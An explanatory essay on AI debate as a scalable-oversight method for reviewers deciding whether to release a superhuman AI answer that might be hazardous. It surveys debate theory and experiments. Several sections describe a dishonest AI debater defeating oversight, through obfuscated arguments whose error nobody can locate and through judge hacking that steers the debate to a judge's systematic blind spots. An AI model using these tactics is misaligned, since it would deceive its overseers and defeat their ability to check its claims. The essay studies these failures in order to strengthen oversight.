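# Using AI debate to judge whether a superhuman answer is too dangerous to release

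## The question and the terms it needs

In AI debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Debate belongs to scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It could help reviewers who must decide whether to publish or withhold an AI's answer that they cannot understand. Publishing an answer that lets somebody cause mass harm cannot be undone, while withholding a harmless one loses whatever good it would have done. The reviewers cannot tell whether the answer is dangerous by reading it, so they might have two AI systems debate that question.

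Here, a superhuman answer is one that its reviewers cannot fully check or understand. Whether an answer is superhuman depends on who reviews it, since a page of algebra may be superhuman to a panel of lawyers but routine to a mathematician. Cases are harder when no better-qualified panel exists.

### Mathematics that few people can follow

Such answers already exist. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. According to *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* in The Indian Express, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Nearly all the results came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt.

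Reading the manuscripts takes longer. Infobae, in *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), reports that Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, said a colleague could not understand the paper on one of that colleague's favourite problems. Hindustan Times, in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), described the papers with which AI laboratories had recently flooded the field as "almost impenetrable to human minds". Fakti, in *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing the news site Retraction Watch, reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and reworked 14 others. A company representative said about half of the results were published without full verification.

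Some of the results can be checked without relying on a human reader. About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A successful check is strong evidence that the theorem written in Lean is true, but it does not guarantee that the accompanying manuscript is sound. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge examined OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, Hindustan Times reported. Hansen still thought that the Lean code probably contained a solution. A check also does not establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science noted in *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

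It also gives no information about what people could do with the result. A theorem that ruined a widely used cipher would pass just as a theorem about infinite groups would. OpenAI's next announcement, on 26 October, illustrates the difference between correctness and consequences. One of its results was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. The company released the AI's output before its consequences were understood, so that experts could begin to work them out. It held back another result, a 1,147-page proof concerning the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics, while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee's stated condition for release was that its members be convinced the proof was correct, with no requirement that they assess its danger.

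Apparently, no one has shown that any of the October manuscripts is dangerous either. The Tom's Hardware article *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* mentions suggestions that the newest models' combined skill in mathematics and hacking could undermine cryptography, but it doesn't link those suggestions to a particular manuscript. The release is an example of answers that reviewers cannot follow, but it is still a supposition that one of them might also be harmful.

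### What a hazard claim asserts

A hazard claim is the claim that releasing a specific answer would enable someone to cause catastrophic harm. The idea is narrower than that of an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause it. That definition includes harms such as embarrassment, spoiled endings and lost business.

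Reviewers of a superhuman answer cannot stipulate that it is true, as Bostrom could with the information he considered. A recipe that does not work usually won't help anyone cause harm, so the dispute must also cover whether the answer is correct. A proof checker like Lean can sometimes settle that question.

Bostrom's typology also explains why withholding the text may not be enough. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. Merely showing that something is possible can help. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially potent possibility, even one already in print. Reviewers who withhold a manuscript and announce why may therefore release part of the hazard, and Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression shows an adversary where to look. The transcript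 of a debate about whether an answer is dangerous would need the same care as the answer itself.

How alarming an answer looks matters less than its uplift. Uplift is how much the answer raises a person's chance of causing harm, compared with not having it. A long description of something found in every university library may provide almost no uplift. Reviewers can make two kinds of error, a missed hazard (judging a dangerous answer safe) and a false alarm (judging a safe answer dangerous).

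Early writing on AI safety dealt with this problem by restricting what the AI could do. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the Oracle AI, a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. It criticises various methods of controlling such a system and finds that even this narrow design poses considerable difficulties. One difficulty in deciding whether to release an answer is that safety depends heavily on whoever reads it, and a reader who cannot follow the answer is a poor safeguard. Debate is an attempt to help that reader judge the answer.

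### One debate from start to finish

Suppose an AI has written a 400-page manuscript describing a new attack on the mathematical problem that a common cipher relies on. Lean has accepted the proofs. The hazard claim is that publication would let a well-funded group break the cipher. One AI system, the hazard side, argues that the manuscript is dangerous to release, and another, the safe side, argues that it is not. The judge is a civil servant who knows only school mathematics.

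Both sides agree that the cipher's keys have size *n* = 1,024 and that the best published attack takes 2^(*n*/8) steps, or 2^128, which no computer could finish. They also agree that the new attack takes 2^(*c*√*n*) steps, and that the manuscript proves a constant *c* exists without working out its value.

The hazard side opens by claiming that *c* is 2. The square root of 1,024 is 32, so the attack would need 2^(2 × 32) = 2^64 steps, about 18 billion billion, which a rich organisation could manage. The safe side opens by claiming that *c* is 5, so the attack would need 2^160 steps. That is more than the published attack needs, so there would be no uplift.

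The rebuttals narrow the disagreement to how much one stage of the attack adds to *c*. The safe side says that *c* is a sum over three stages and that the second stage alone adds 4. The hazard side replies that the second stage adds only 1, because a lemma on page 212 lets the attacker reuse earlier work. The safe side answers that the lemma holds only while a certain quantity is below 100, and that the quantity is above 100 for keys of this size.

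The judge now asks what the formula for this quantity is and whether both sides accept it. Both sides agree that it is 2√*n*. The judge calculates the value, gets 64, sees that the lemma applies, and rules for the hazard side.

The judge has read perhaps half a page of the manuscript, checked one multiplication, and taken the rest on trust. A hazard claim rests on sub-claims: that the attack works, that somebody can afford it, and that somebody would want to try it. The safe side could have challenged any of these and chose the one it thought weakest. When that challenge failed, the judge had some reason to believe that challenges to the others would have failed too. This inference is only as good as the safe side's ability to find the weakest sub-claim, so the two debaters need to be about equally strong.

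Consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, removes the debater who argues that the answer is safe. The remaining AI, which may be arguing for a falsehood, advises the judge and answers the judge's questions. If the lemma on page 212 hurts this consultant's case, nobody has a reason to bring it up. Experimenters can compare the two procedures to see what the opponent contributes.

Cross-examination, an optional addition to a debate, lets the judge or the opponent question a debater, or a separate copy of it, and look for contradictory answers. The copy is useful because it does not know how the argument has developed since it was made. If the debater arguing for safety says that the second stage costs 4, and its copy, asked the same question without that later context, says 1, the judge has found a contradiction without needing to understand the second stage.

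In single-critic review, one AI gives an answer, another points out flaws in it, and the exchange ends there. If the critic had falsely claimed that the lemma fails for keys of this size, nobody would have corrected the claim for the civil servant.

### Where the proposal came from

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the procedure in *AI safety via debate*, when all three were at OpenAI. They observed that people can often judge an answer they could not have produced, much as a novice can tell that a robot has done a backflip. On harder tasks, people can no longer do this reliably because a flaw may be too subtle for them to see. An AI could point the flaw out, which is roughly single-critic review, but its criticism may also be flawed, as may any criticism of that criticism, and so on. Debate continues this exchange until it reaches a claim that a person can judge.

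In the basic debate game, two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange, without asking questions in this version, and picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. Each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements, but before the last one would have been missing relevant information. The debate therefore stops only when one agent believes that no further statement would change the judge's mind. The agents follow one line of argument to its end instead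 of listing everything relevant to Alaska and Bali.

Debate relies on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They supported the idea formally with an analogy to complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, but treated the claim itself as a matter for experiment. The claim can fail if a debater produces an obfuscated argument, a long argument containing an error that neither debater can locate. It can also fail if a debater wins by judge hacking, which means exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of being right.

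In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues describe a case close to the release decision, a debate over a proof thousands of pages long in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice must name the first mistake, so she cannot switch to another lemma when Bob defends the one she chose. The two argue until they reach an inference simple enough for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues expected this to leave readers uneasy, since nobody knew whether people can reliably check logical steps full of words they do not understand. They also note that a debater can reveal an answer a little at a time, so one agent could warn of bad consequences while most of the answer stays hidden. This would help reviewers who want to assess whether a document is dangerous without circulating it.

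Using debate to decide on a release changes two features of the original proposal. Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train AI systems, and a trained agent could simply answer without debating. Reviewers judging a manuscript need the debate itself. In the original game, the agents also choose what to argue and may agree, so neither has to lie. If one debater is instead assigned to argue that the manuscript is hazardous and the other that it is safe, one of them may have to defend a position it has reason to think false.

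### A forecast in place of a known answer

The first test of debate used pictures of handwritten digits. Two AI players saw a digit that the judge, an image classifier, could not see. Each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and they took turns revealing single pixels. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six pixels picked at random. It sided with the honest player on 88.9% when the players chose the six pixels and the liar had to commit to its lie in advance. Irving and colleagues could calculate these percentages because every picture was labeled with the correct digit.

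Most later tests have likewise used questions with a known right answer, which the experimenters hide from the judge and then use to score the verdict. A hazard claim has no known answer to score against. It is a forecast of what other people could do, which depends on their skill, their money, what else they know and how well others defend themselves. Later events are also a poor check. If reviewers release an answer and a catastrophe follows, they learn that they missed the hazard only after the harm they hoped to prevent. If nothing happens for five years, the answer may have been safe, or nobody may have tried to misuse it yet. If they withhold a safe answer, they may never discover the mistake.

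The invented debate about the cipher had a clear end because the safe side based its case on a number. It could have argued instead that banks and governments would replace the cipher before anyone could build the attack. Neither a half page of the manuscript nor a multiplication could have settled that claim. Irving and colleagues recognized part of this difficulty. For arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, they suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater who made it had overstated it. They also noted that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge and that the idea would need experiments.

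A judge who does well in the existing tests has shown that they can pick the debater who is right about a fact somebody already knows. It is a different task to pick the debater who better predicts what strangers will do with a document, and no published experiment appears to have tested human judges on this task with a superhuman answer.

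## What the proofs about debate show and assume

In the invented debate about the cipher, a civil servant settled a dispute over 400 pages with one multiplication. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debate can shrink a very wide range of disputes in this way if both debaters play perfectly. Real debaters play imperfectly, and most of the theory since then concerns what a judge can still trust when they do.

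### Halving a disagreement

Anyone can apply this rule: square a number, add 1, and keep the last four digits. Starting from 7, the rule gives 0050, then 2501, then 5002. Alice says what number comes out after 1,024 steps, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge has time to apply the rule only once.

Alice must first state the number she gets after step 512. If her final number is wrong, at least one half of her calculation contains a mistake, and Bob must say which half. Alice then states the number in the middle of that half, Bob chooses again, and so on. Suppose Alice made a mistake at step 4. Bob chooses the first half eight times, which leaves steps 1 to 4. Alice says step 2 gives 2501, which is correct, so Bob chooses steps 3 and 4. She says step 3 gives 5002, which is also correct, so Bob chooses step 4. After ten halvings, they disagree only about whether step 4 turns 5002 into 0015,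 as Alice claims. The judge squares 5002, adds 1 and gets 25,020,005. The last four digits are 0005, so Bob wins.

Alice would still lose if she told new lies along the way. Every stretch Bob chooses starts from a number they both accept and ends at one he knows is false, so it must contain a false step. If Alice had told the truth throughout, Bob could not have won, because the last step would always be correct. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one round, so a calculation of 2^300 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, would take 300 rounds.

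### The questions that a perfect debate can settle

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For a question 100 characters long, a computer can easily run 100², or 10,000, steps, but it could not feasibly run 2^100. Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions that computer scientists call P. If one AI can give the judge evidence to check, the judge can also answer the questions in NP. For example, a judge that could never find the factors of a huge number can multiply two proposed factors and check whether the product equals that number.

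The judge can answer more questions if a second AI replies to the first, and still more with each extra round of argument. If the number of rounds may also grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can answer every question in PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a modest (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes. Because a computer can reuse its memory, a small machine can run for a very long time. For example, a 100-bit counter can step through 2^100 values. The calculation above needed only enough memory for four digits and a step count, so Alice could describe any midpoint in a few characters.

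PSPACE includes deciding which player wins from a given Go position when the number of turns is limited. It also includes counting the primes below 2^*n*, for which the best method Irving and colleagues knew of takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps. In a debate, Alice states the total and splits it between the two halves of the range, and Bob says which half she has miscounted. They repeat this within the half Bob picks until one number is left. The judge checks that the totals add up and whether that number is prime.

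In symbols, a debate about a question *q* asks whether

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

is true. In words, Alice has an opening statement *x*₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (*x*₁), she has a further statement *x*₂, and so on, until the judge *H* rules in her favour. Every question in PSPACE can take this form, which is a textbook result, so the 2018 proof is only two sentences long. It establishes that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play gives the right answer.

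Optimal play means that each debater always finds the best available statement, no matter how much computing that takes. Bob could choose the right half each time because he had run all 1,024 steps himself, but nobody can run 2^300 steps. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The result is still encouraging because it means a weak judge need not limit what strong debaters can establish.

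They noted two other restrictions that matter for a release decision. First, the halving game for simulations works only if each step has a single possible outcome. If a step involves chance, Alice's midpoint may differ from Bob's without either having made a mistake. Second, debaters need evidence that they cannot fake. Two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin. A similar problem arises with the budget of a hostile group that might use a dangerous manuscript. The hazard side can say that the group has a billion dollars and the safe side can say that it has a million, but neither can show the judge the group's accounts.

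### Physics puzzles and slippery words

The first serious attempt to run such debates with people used physics puzzles. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how their team tested the 2018 procedure with humans as both debaters and judges. Each puzzle had a clear answer and was easy for some experts but confusing for most other people. One expert argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, in front of a judge who lacked their expertise.

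Free discussion went badly, even with intelligent and motivated judges. The dishonest debater could call a question ambiguous, change the subject, or speak first and frame the puzzle misleadingly. They could then build on that framing with statements that were individually true, which gave the honest debater little to attack.

The team therefore imposed a structure that resembles the halving game. Both debaters gave an answer at the same time and supported it with sub-claims. Each could object to the other's sub-claims, and the debate moved to one of the objections still in dispute. The debaters repeated this to a fixed depth, and then the judge decided.

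Dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguous words. Suppose a debater claims there are five primes between 0 and 10, three of them between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater answers a challenge to the first sub-claim by listing 2, 3 and 5, and a challenge to the second by listing 5 and 7. Both lists are correct if "between" includes the endpoints, but the debater has counted 5 twice, and there are only four primes. A debate that examines only one sub-claim never produces both lists.

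The team's remedy was cross-examination, which lets the opponent ask an earlier copy of the debater whether the range from 5 to 10 includes 5. If the copy and the debater give the same answer, the opponent can attack whichever sub-claim depends on the other meaning.

With this addition, perfect debaters can settle questions in a larger class, NEXP, instead of only those in PSPACE, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, also notes. A question belongs to NEXP if a correct "yes" has a proof that a computer could check, even if the proof is exponentially long. No debater could write out such a proof, but cross-examination forces a debater to answer as though the whole proof were already written down. The debaters must still be able to compute any detail on request.

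### Errors that neither debater can find

Cross-examination stopped helping when the dishonest debater did not know where the mistake in its own argument was. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters can tell from the false conclusion that the argument contains an error, but the dishonest debater knows no more than its opponent about where the error is, so it has nothing to conceal and its copies all give the same answers.

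Suppose the safe side argues in 1,000 steps that the new attack on the cipher cannot work, and exactly one step is false. The hazard side has good reason to reject the conclusion, because it has used the attack to break a toy version of the cipher, but it cannot find the false step. If it challenges a step at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. Repeatedly halving the argument does no better, because the hazard side must guess which half contains the error about ten times in a row, with an even chance each time. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 10% chance of finding the error.

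An honest argument may also have 1,000 steps, and the judge has almost no way to tell it from the flawed one. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and will be correct 999 times out of 1,000 if it is flawed. In both cases, one debater says that an error is unlikely enough for the judge to trust the argument, and the other says there is probably an error somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a factoring challenge. Their honest debater argues that it has smaller prime factors because it fails a primality test, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above *X*, so it has none at all. The honest debater knows that one of these two claims is false, but cannot tell which without learning something about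 the factors. Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would fool anyone for long, because the honest debater could point out that proving a test reliable is much easier than ruling out every factor.

Barnes and Christiano's physics examples were harder to dismiss. They published argument trees for puzzles about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Near the top of each tree, nobody could easily tell which half contained the mistake, and the only obvious way to find it was to read every part. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

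They also described a method, in which the dishonest debater keeps splitting a false claim into smaller ones. After enough rounds, the debater either is defending a sub-claim that happens to be true, which is easy, or has been allowed to assume so many false ones that almost any conclusion would follow.

This evidence comes from debates among a small group of team members and their contractors, and Barnes acknowledged that they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. She also thought that AI systems might be able to use the tactic even if people were not naturally very good at it. The work showed that the tactic can succeed in ordinary language, but it did not measure how often it would.

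One suggested remedy was a second debate about whether the first argument was obfuscated. Barnes replied that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many problems, and that the expert may be unable to break that intuition into steps a judge can check. Another suggestion was to make both debaters write out their whole arguments in advance, so that each could quote the other's unsupported statements. Barnes agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write out. Debaters with polynomial time could then help the judge answer only questions in MA, a class of questions with short proofs that a judge can check using random sampling. MA is probably much smaller than PSPACE.

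A judge can still trust some long arguments. If every 1,000-step argument for a particular false conclusion had to contain at least 100 bad steps, a judge who checked 22 steps at random would find a bad one about nine times in ten. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely on arguments that are short enough to search for flaws, or that could be wrong only if they had many flaws. They thought many important decisions could not be based on either kind.

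They distinguished knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by finding patterns in data, and said that debate mainly checks the first kind. For example, an analyst can work out the number of steps in an attack on a cipher by reasoning, but an intelligence analyst's sense that a certain group would try the attack comes largely from having watched many groups.

### Debaters with limited computing power

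*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. The honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more, and the judge does much less work than the debaters. The paper also covers procedures that involve chance, which the halving game could not.

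The method starts from a procedure that people could carry out if they had enough time. Suppose the procedure for reviewing a chemistry manuscript has 10,000 questions, such as whether an ingredient is for sale, and a rule for combining the answers into a verdict. Nobody has time to ask an expert all 10,000. Alice predicts the expert's answer to each one and applies the rule. Bob then challenges one of her answers that he thinks is wrong, and the judge asks the expert only that question.

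Obfuscation doesn't help a dishonest Alice in this debate, because Bob can work through the same 10,000 questions with about the same effort and see where her answers differ from his. In the physics debates, the dishonest expert designed the argument, and the honest expert had no practical way to recompute every part of it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) discusses extensions of the model and how they relate to that problem.

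The guarantee covers only the verdict that the full procedure would have produced. If the 10,000 questions leave out the one that matters, or the rule combines their answers badly, even a perfect debate will reproduce the bad verdict. Reviewers could write the procedure for familiar kinds of hazard, but they would have more trouble with a superhuman answer because they don't understand it well enough to know what to ask.

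### Estimating errors instead of locating them

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) returns to debates in which one side chooses how to break up the problem. In its protocol, the prover splits a claim into sub-claims. The estimator must give a probability that each sub-claim is true, but does not have to find a false one. The prover then challenges an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that sub-claim.

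In the thousand-step argument about the cipher, the safe side would be the prover and the hazard side the estimator. The hazard side could rate every step as 99.9% likely to be true. Each step then has a 0.1% chance of being the false one, and over 1,000 steps these chances add up to 100%. The hazard side can therefore claim without contradiction that nearly every step is right and the conclusion is certainly wrong. To beat it, the safe side would have to show that some estimate is badly off, which it can't do because it doesn't know where the error is either. If it picks a step at random and argues that the estimate is too low, it will usually be right, but only by a tenth of a percentage point.

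The same tactic would work against an honest prover with an equally fragile argument. The estimator could again rate each of 1,000 true steps at 99.9%, which is too small an understatement for the prover to exploit, and conclude that the argument probably fails. The protocol therefore has a stability condition, which requires that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims not change the answer. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all be true breaks this condition. A conclusion that needs only 600 of 1,000 separate observations to be correct would satisfy it, since lowering each probability by 0.1 percentage points hardly changes how many are likely to be correct.

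It is unclear how many true and important claims have stable arguments. A mathematical proof usually fails if any step fails, although a proof checker like Lean can check the mathematical part of a hazard claim. The claim that somebody could misuse the answer may rest on a few broad conditions, and five conditions can each lose a tenth of a point without much effect on the claim. But each condition may rest on hundreds of smaller ones.

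The choice of prover would also affect which mistakes reviewers make, because a prover with a true claim still loses if its argument is unstable. If the safe side has to act as prover, an unstable argument would lead reviewers to withhold a harmless answer, which is a false alarm. If the hazard side is the prover, an unstable argument could lead reviewers to release a dangerous answer. Reviewers who fear missed hazards more than false alarms would want the safe side to be the prover, but they would have to accept that some harmless answers could never pass.

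### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. Their measure, Debate Query Complexity, is the smallest number of bits (0s and 1s) the judge must read from the question and the transcript for the honest debater to always be able to win. The length of the transcript, which may be enormous, doesn't count toward the measure.

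They first consider a calculation built from simple logic gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then either accepts her work or gives the address of one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. With 1,024 gates, the address takes ten bits. The judge reads the address, the gate's two inputs and the output Alice wrote for it, and checks them against the gate's four-line truth table. That is 13 bits in total, and for a calculation with *s* gates the judge has to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. They call this cross-examination, although Bob only points to an output Alice has already written and doesn't question a copy of her.

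They then apply the same trick to the judge. Suppose a judge would normally do a polynomial amount of work to reach a verdict after a long debate. Alice can write out that work too, and Bob can point to one mistake in it, so a second judge has to check only that line. The researchers use this to prove that a judge can settle any question in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question. They prove the same for PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class in which the judge also gets a fixed sheet of helpful information for each question length. Questions outside PSPACE/poly cannot be settled by reading so few bits.

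If an answer depends on every bit of an *n*-bit question, the judge must read at least log₂(*n*) bits, and choosing at random what to read can reduce that minimum by only about three bits. For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of queries at around 20, which is log₂(*n*) alone. If the judge's original work would have taken *n*² gates, or a trillion, the bound from their proof would be about 43. Both are tiny compared with the number of bits in the transcript.

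Human reviewers shouldn't expect to settle a release decision with 20 queries, though. Each query in the theorem retrieves one bit, and the judge needs no expertise to compare three bits with a table. Judging whether a terrorist group could recruit a skilled chemist is much harder, even if it counts as one query. The proof also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the faulty gate, however obfuscated Alice's argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power among their open problems, along with opaque judges such as language models, questions about human values, and whether debates between real language models would need nearly as few queries.

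### When the judge gets the last step wrong

All these results require the judge to be right about the small question left at the end. Theorists often represent human judgment as an oracle, a black box that returns an answer to any question. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, the oracle returns a single bit representing the human verdict on a question, and the aim is to consult it as rarely as possible. In such a model, people cannot be wrong about a question they answer directly, because their answer defines what is correct.

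In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Hilton and Irving represent human judgment with an oracle that, like a person, can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Random mistakes are fairly easy to handle. If a judge is right 80% of the time and errs at random, the majority of nine independent attempts will be right about 98% of the time. Systematic mistakes are harder, because a judge who misunderstands a technical term will give the same wrong answer all nine times. Hilton and Irving note that the UK AI Security Institute, in its plan for a safety case based on debate, and Anthropic, in its research agenda, both identify systematic human error as a weak point.

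*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) that such errors could let a dishonest debater win. This is judge hacking, and the structure of a debate makes it easier. Suppose a debate could end on any of 1,000 small questions and the judge would answer 990 of them correctly. Testing the judge on random questions would show an accuracy of 99%. But a dishonest debater who knows the judge's weaknesses can steer each debate to one of the other ten questions, so the judge may be wrong every time.

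For this reason Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial to know how a judge performs on the worst question that a debater can reach, and average accuracy gives little information about that. An examiner would struggle to find that question, particularly if the debaters understand the judge better than the examiner does.

They suggest that juries of different kinds of people might help. Suppose each of three judges has ten blind spots among the 1,000 questions, scattered independently. The chance that at least two judges are wrong about any one question is then about 3 in 10,000, so the majority is wrong on an average of 0.3 questions, compared with ten for a single judge. With five judges the average falls to about 0.01. But if the judges all have the same blind spots, the majority is wrong on all ten questions, however many judges there are. Voudouris and colleagues expect larger juries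 to fail in this way when their members share a bias.

They leave open how to set up such a jury, including whether its members should discuss the case, how much weight their confidence should carry, and whether AI models should sit beside people. Carro and colleagues have since tried some of these arrangements on people. Such arrangements are probably needed, because in another experiment with human judges, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), no type of reason they gave for their verdicts protected them from the biases under study.

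### Which assumptions a hazard claim strains

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives solving a system of equations, choosing a restaurant and comparing two immigration policies as examples of questions for a debate. The proofs fit the equations best. A hazard claim contains some questions of that sort and others that resemble the choice between immigration policies, so it strains their assumptions unevenly:

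1. Each debater wants to win, and neither gains by helping the other. A hazard claim puts no special pressure on this, although reviewers would need to know that both AI systems are really trying.

2. The debaters can show the judge the evidence, and neither can fake it. A manuscript meets this condition, since either debater can quote from it. The plans, money and skills of people who might misuse it usually do not.

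3. A fixed rule leads from the evidence to one answer. This holds for the number of steps that an attack on a cipher takes. It does not hold for whether banks will replace the cipher in time, because no agreed calculation gives the answer.

4. The honest debater can afford to find the false step, or has an argument that small doubts do not overturn. A superhuman answer strains this because it may be long and unfamiliar to the debaters as well as the judge. Checking the mathematical parts by computer would relieve some of the strain.

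5. The judge is right about every question on which a debater can make the debate end. This is perhaps the most serious difficulty. Catastrophes are rare, so judges have had little chance to learn from their mistakes about them, and fear of a disaster could push a whole jury in the same direction.

6. The question is one of fact. Reviewers also have to decide how much risk they will accept in return for the benefits of an answer, and a proof that debate finds the truth gives them no threshold.

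## Whether a hazard claim breaks into parts a judge can check

Debate narrows a large dispute to one small question, so it can help with a hazard claim only if the claim divides into questions that the judge can answer. The outline of such a claim is simple. Somebody could use the answer, by some route, to cause catastrophic harm, and defenders could not stop them. In symbols, the hazard side asserts

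∃*u* ∃*r* ∀*d* *Harm*(*u*, *r*, *d*).

The debater arguing that the answer is dangerous claims that some user *u* could cause harm by some route *r* that no defence *d* would stop. The debater arguing that it is safe claims that for every user and every route, some defence works.

### One route is enough

The hazard side needs only one working route to harm, while the safe side has to deny all of them. Debate makes the safe side's task easier, because it only has to answer the routes the hazard side names. With perfect debaters this would not make the verdict less reliable, since the hazard side would always name the best route. Real debaters may overlook that route, so a verdict for the safe side means only that the hazard side found no route it could defend, which is weaker than saying that no route exists.

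The order of the symbols also matters. Suppose the attack on the cipher threatens two networks, one for payments and one for medical records, and the authorities can upgrade only one this year. Whichever network the hazard side names, the safe side can win by replying that the authorities will upgrade that one. Yet an attacker who waits to see which network they upgrade can attack the other. To allow for this, the claim has to put the defence first: for every defence, there is a user and a route that gets round it (∀*d* ∃*u* ∃*r*). Reviewers would need to choose between the two versions before the debate starts. The defence-first version is more realistic when attackers can see the defences.

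The burdens of proof swap on the question of uplift. The safe side can show that the answer adds little by producing one old paper that already contains the method, while the hazard side has to maintain that no such paper exists anywhere.

The condition "whatever defenders do" is also too strict for most real cases, because reviewers would worry about an answer that had even a 5% chance of leading to a catastrophe. A more practical hazard claim is that release would raise the probability of catastrophe by more than a threshold the reviewers set in advance. The debaters then have to argue about probabilities as well as facts.

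### Looking up, calculating, experimenting and forecasting

The judge in the cipher debate could check some sub-claims by looking them up. The key size is in a public standard, and the safe side can quote the best published attack. Other sub-claims need a calculation that anyone can confirm with a calculator. If the attack takes 2^64 steps and one machine performs a billion steps a second, the attack would take one machine about 585 years and 10,000 machines about three weeks.

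Only an experiment can settle whether the attack runs on real equipment as the proof suggests, or whether people without training can carry out a laboratory procedure. The reviewers may be unable to run that experiment, since a full test of a dangerous procedure is itself dangerous. They could test a harmless stand-in, such as a much smaller key, but the debaters would then argue about how closely it resembled the real case.

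Asking an expert to predict the result is a poor substitute. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. All seven ranges missed it. If each range had really had a 50% chance, and the engineers' errors were unrelated, all seven would have missed in about 1 of every 128 such tests.

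The remaining sub-claims are forecasts of whether a group with enough money will want to break the cipher and whether banks will replace it first. Past cases are the main evidence for how people will behave, and each debater can choose which ones to cite. The debater arguing that the answer is safe to release might count every group that ever threatened an attack and point out how few tried, while the debater arguing that it is dangerous might count only the groups that had the means.

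A route to harm needs all its conditions to hold, so a single calculation can rule it out. If the attack takes 2^160 steps, nobody will carry it out, and the judge can ignore what anyone intends. If the calculation instead shows that the attack is feasible, the hazard side still has to establish the other conditions, including those that depend on forecasts. Debate should therefore be better at ruling out a particular route than at establishing one, although the safe side still has to rule out every route that the hazard side raises.

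### New mechanisms and harmless pieces

For a familiar kind of hazard, reviewers can start from a list of conditions drawn from earlier cases. If an answer describes a mechanism nobody has seen before, the debaters have to draw up the list themselves, and the judge cannot tell what is missing. Specialists also miss things. Slovic and colleagues point out that farmers were widely using the insecticide DDT before scientists had considered that it might have side effects. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems. They presumably understood the hold and the controls separately but missed how a failure in the hold would affect the controls.

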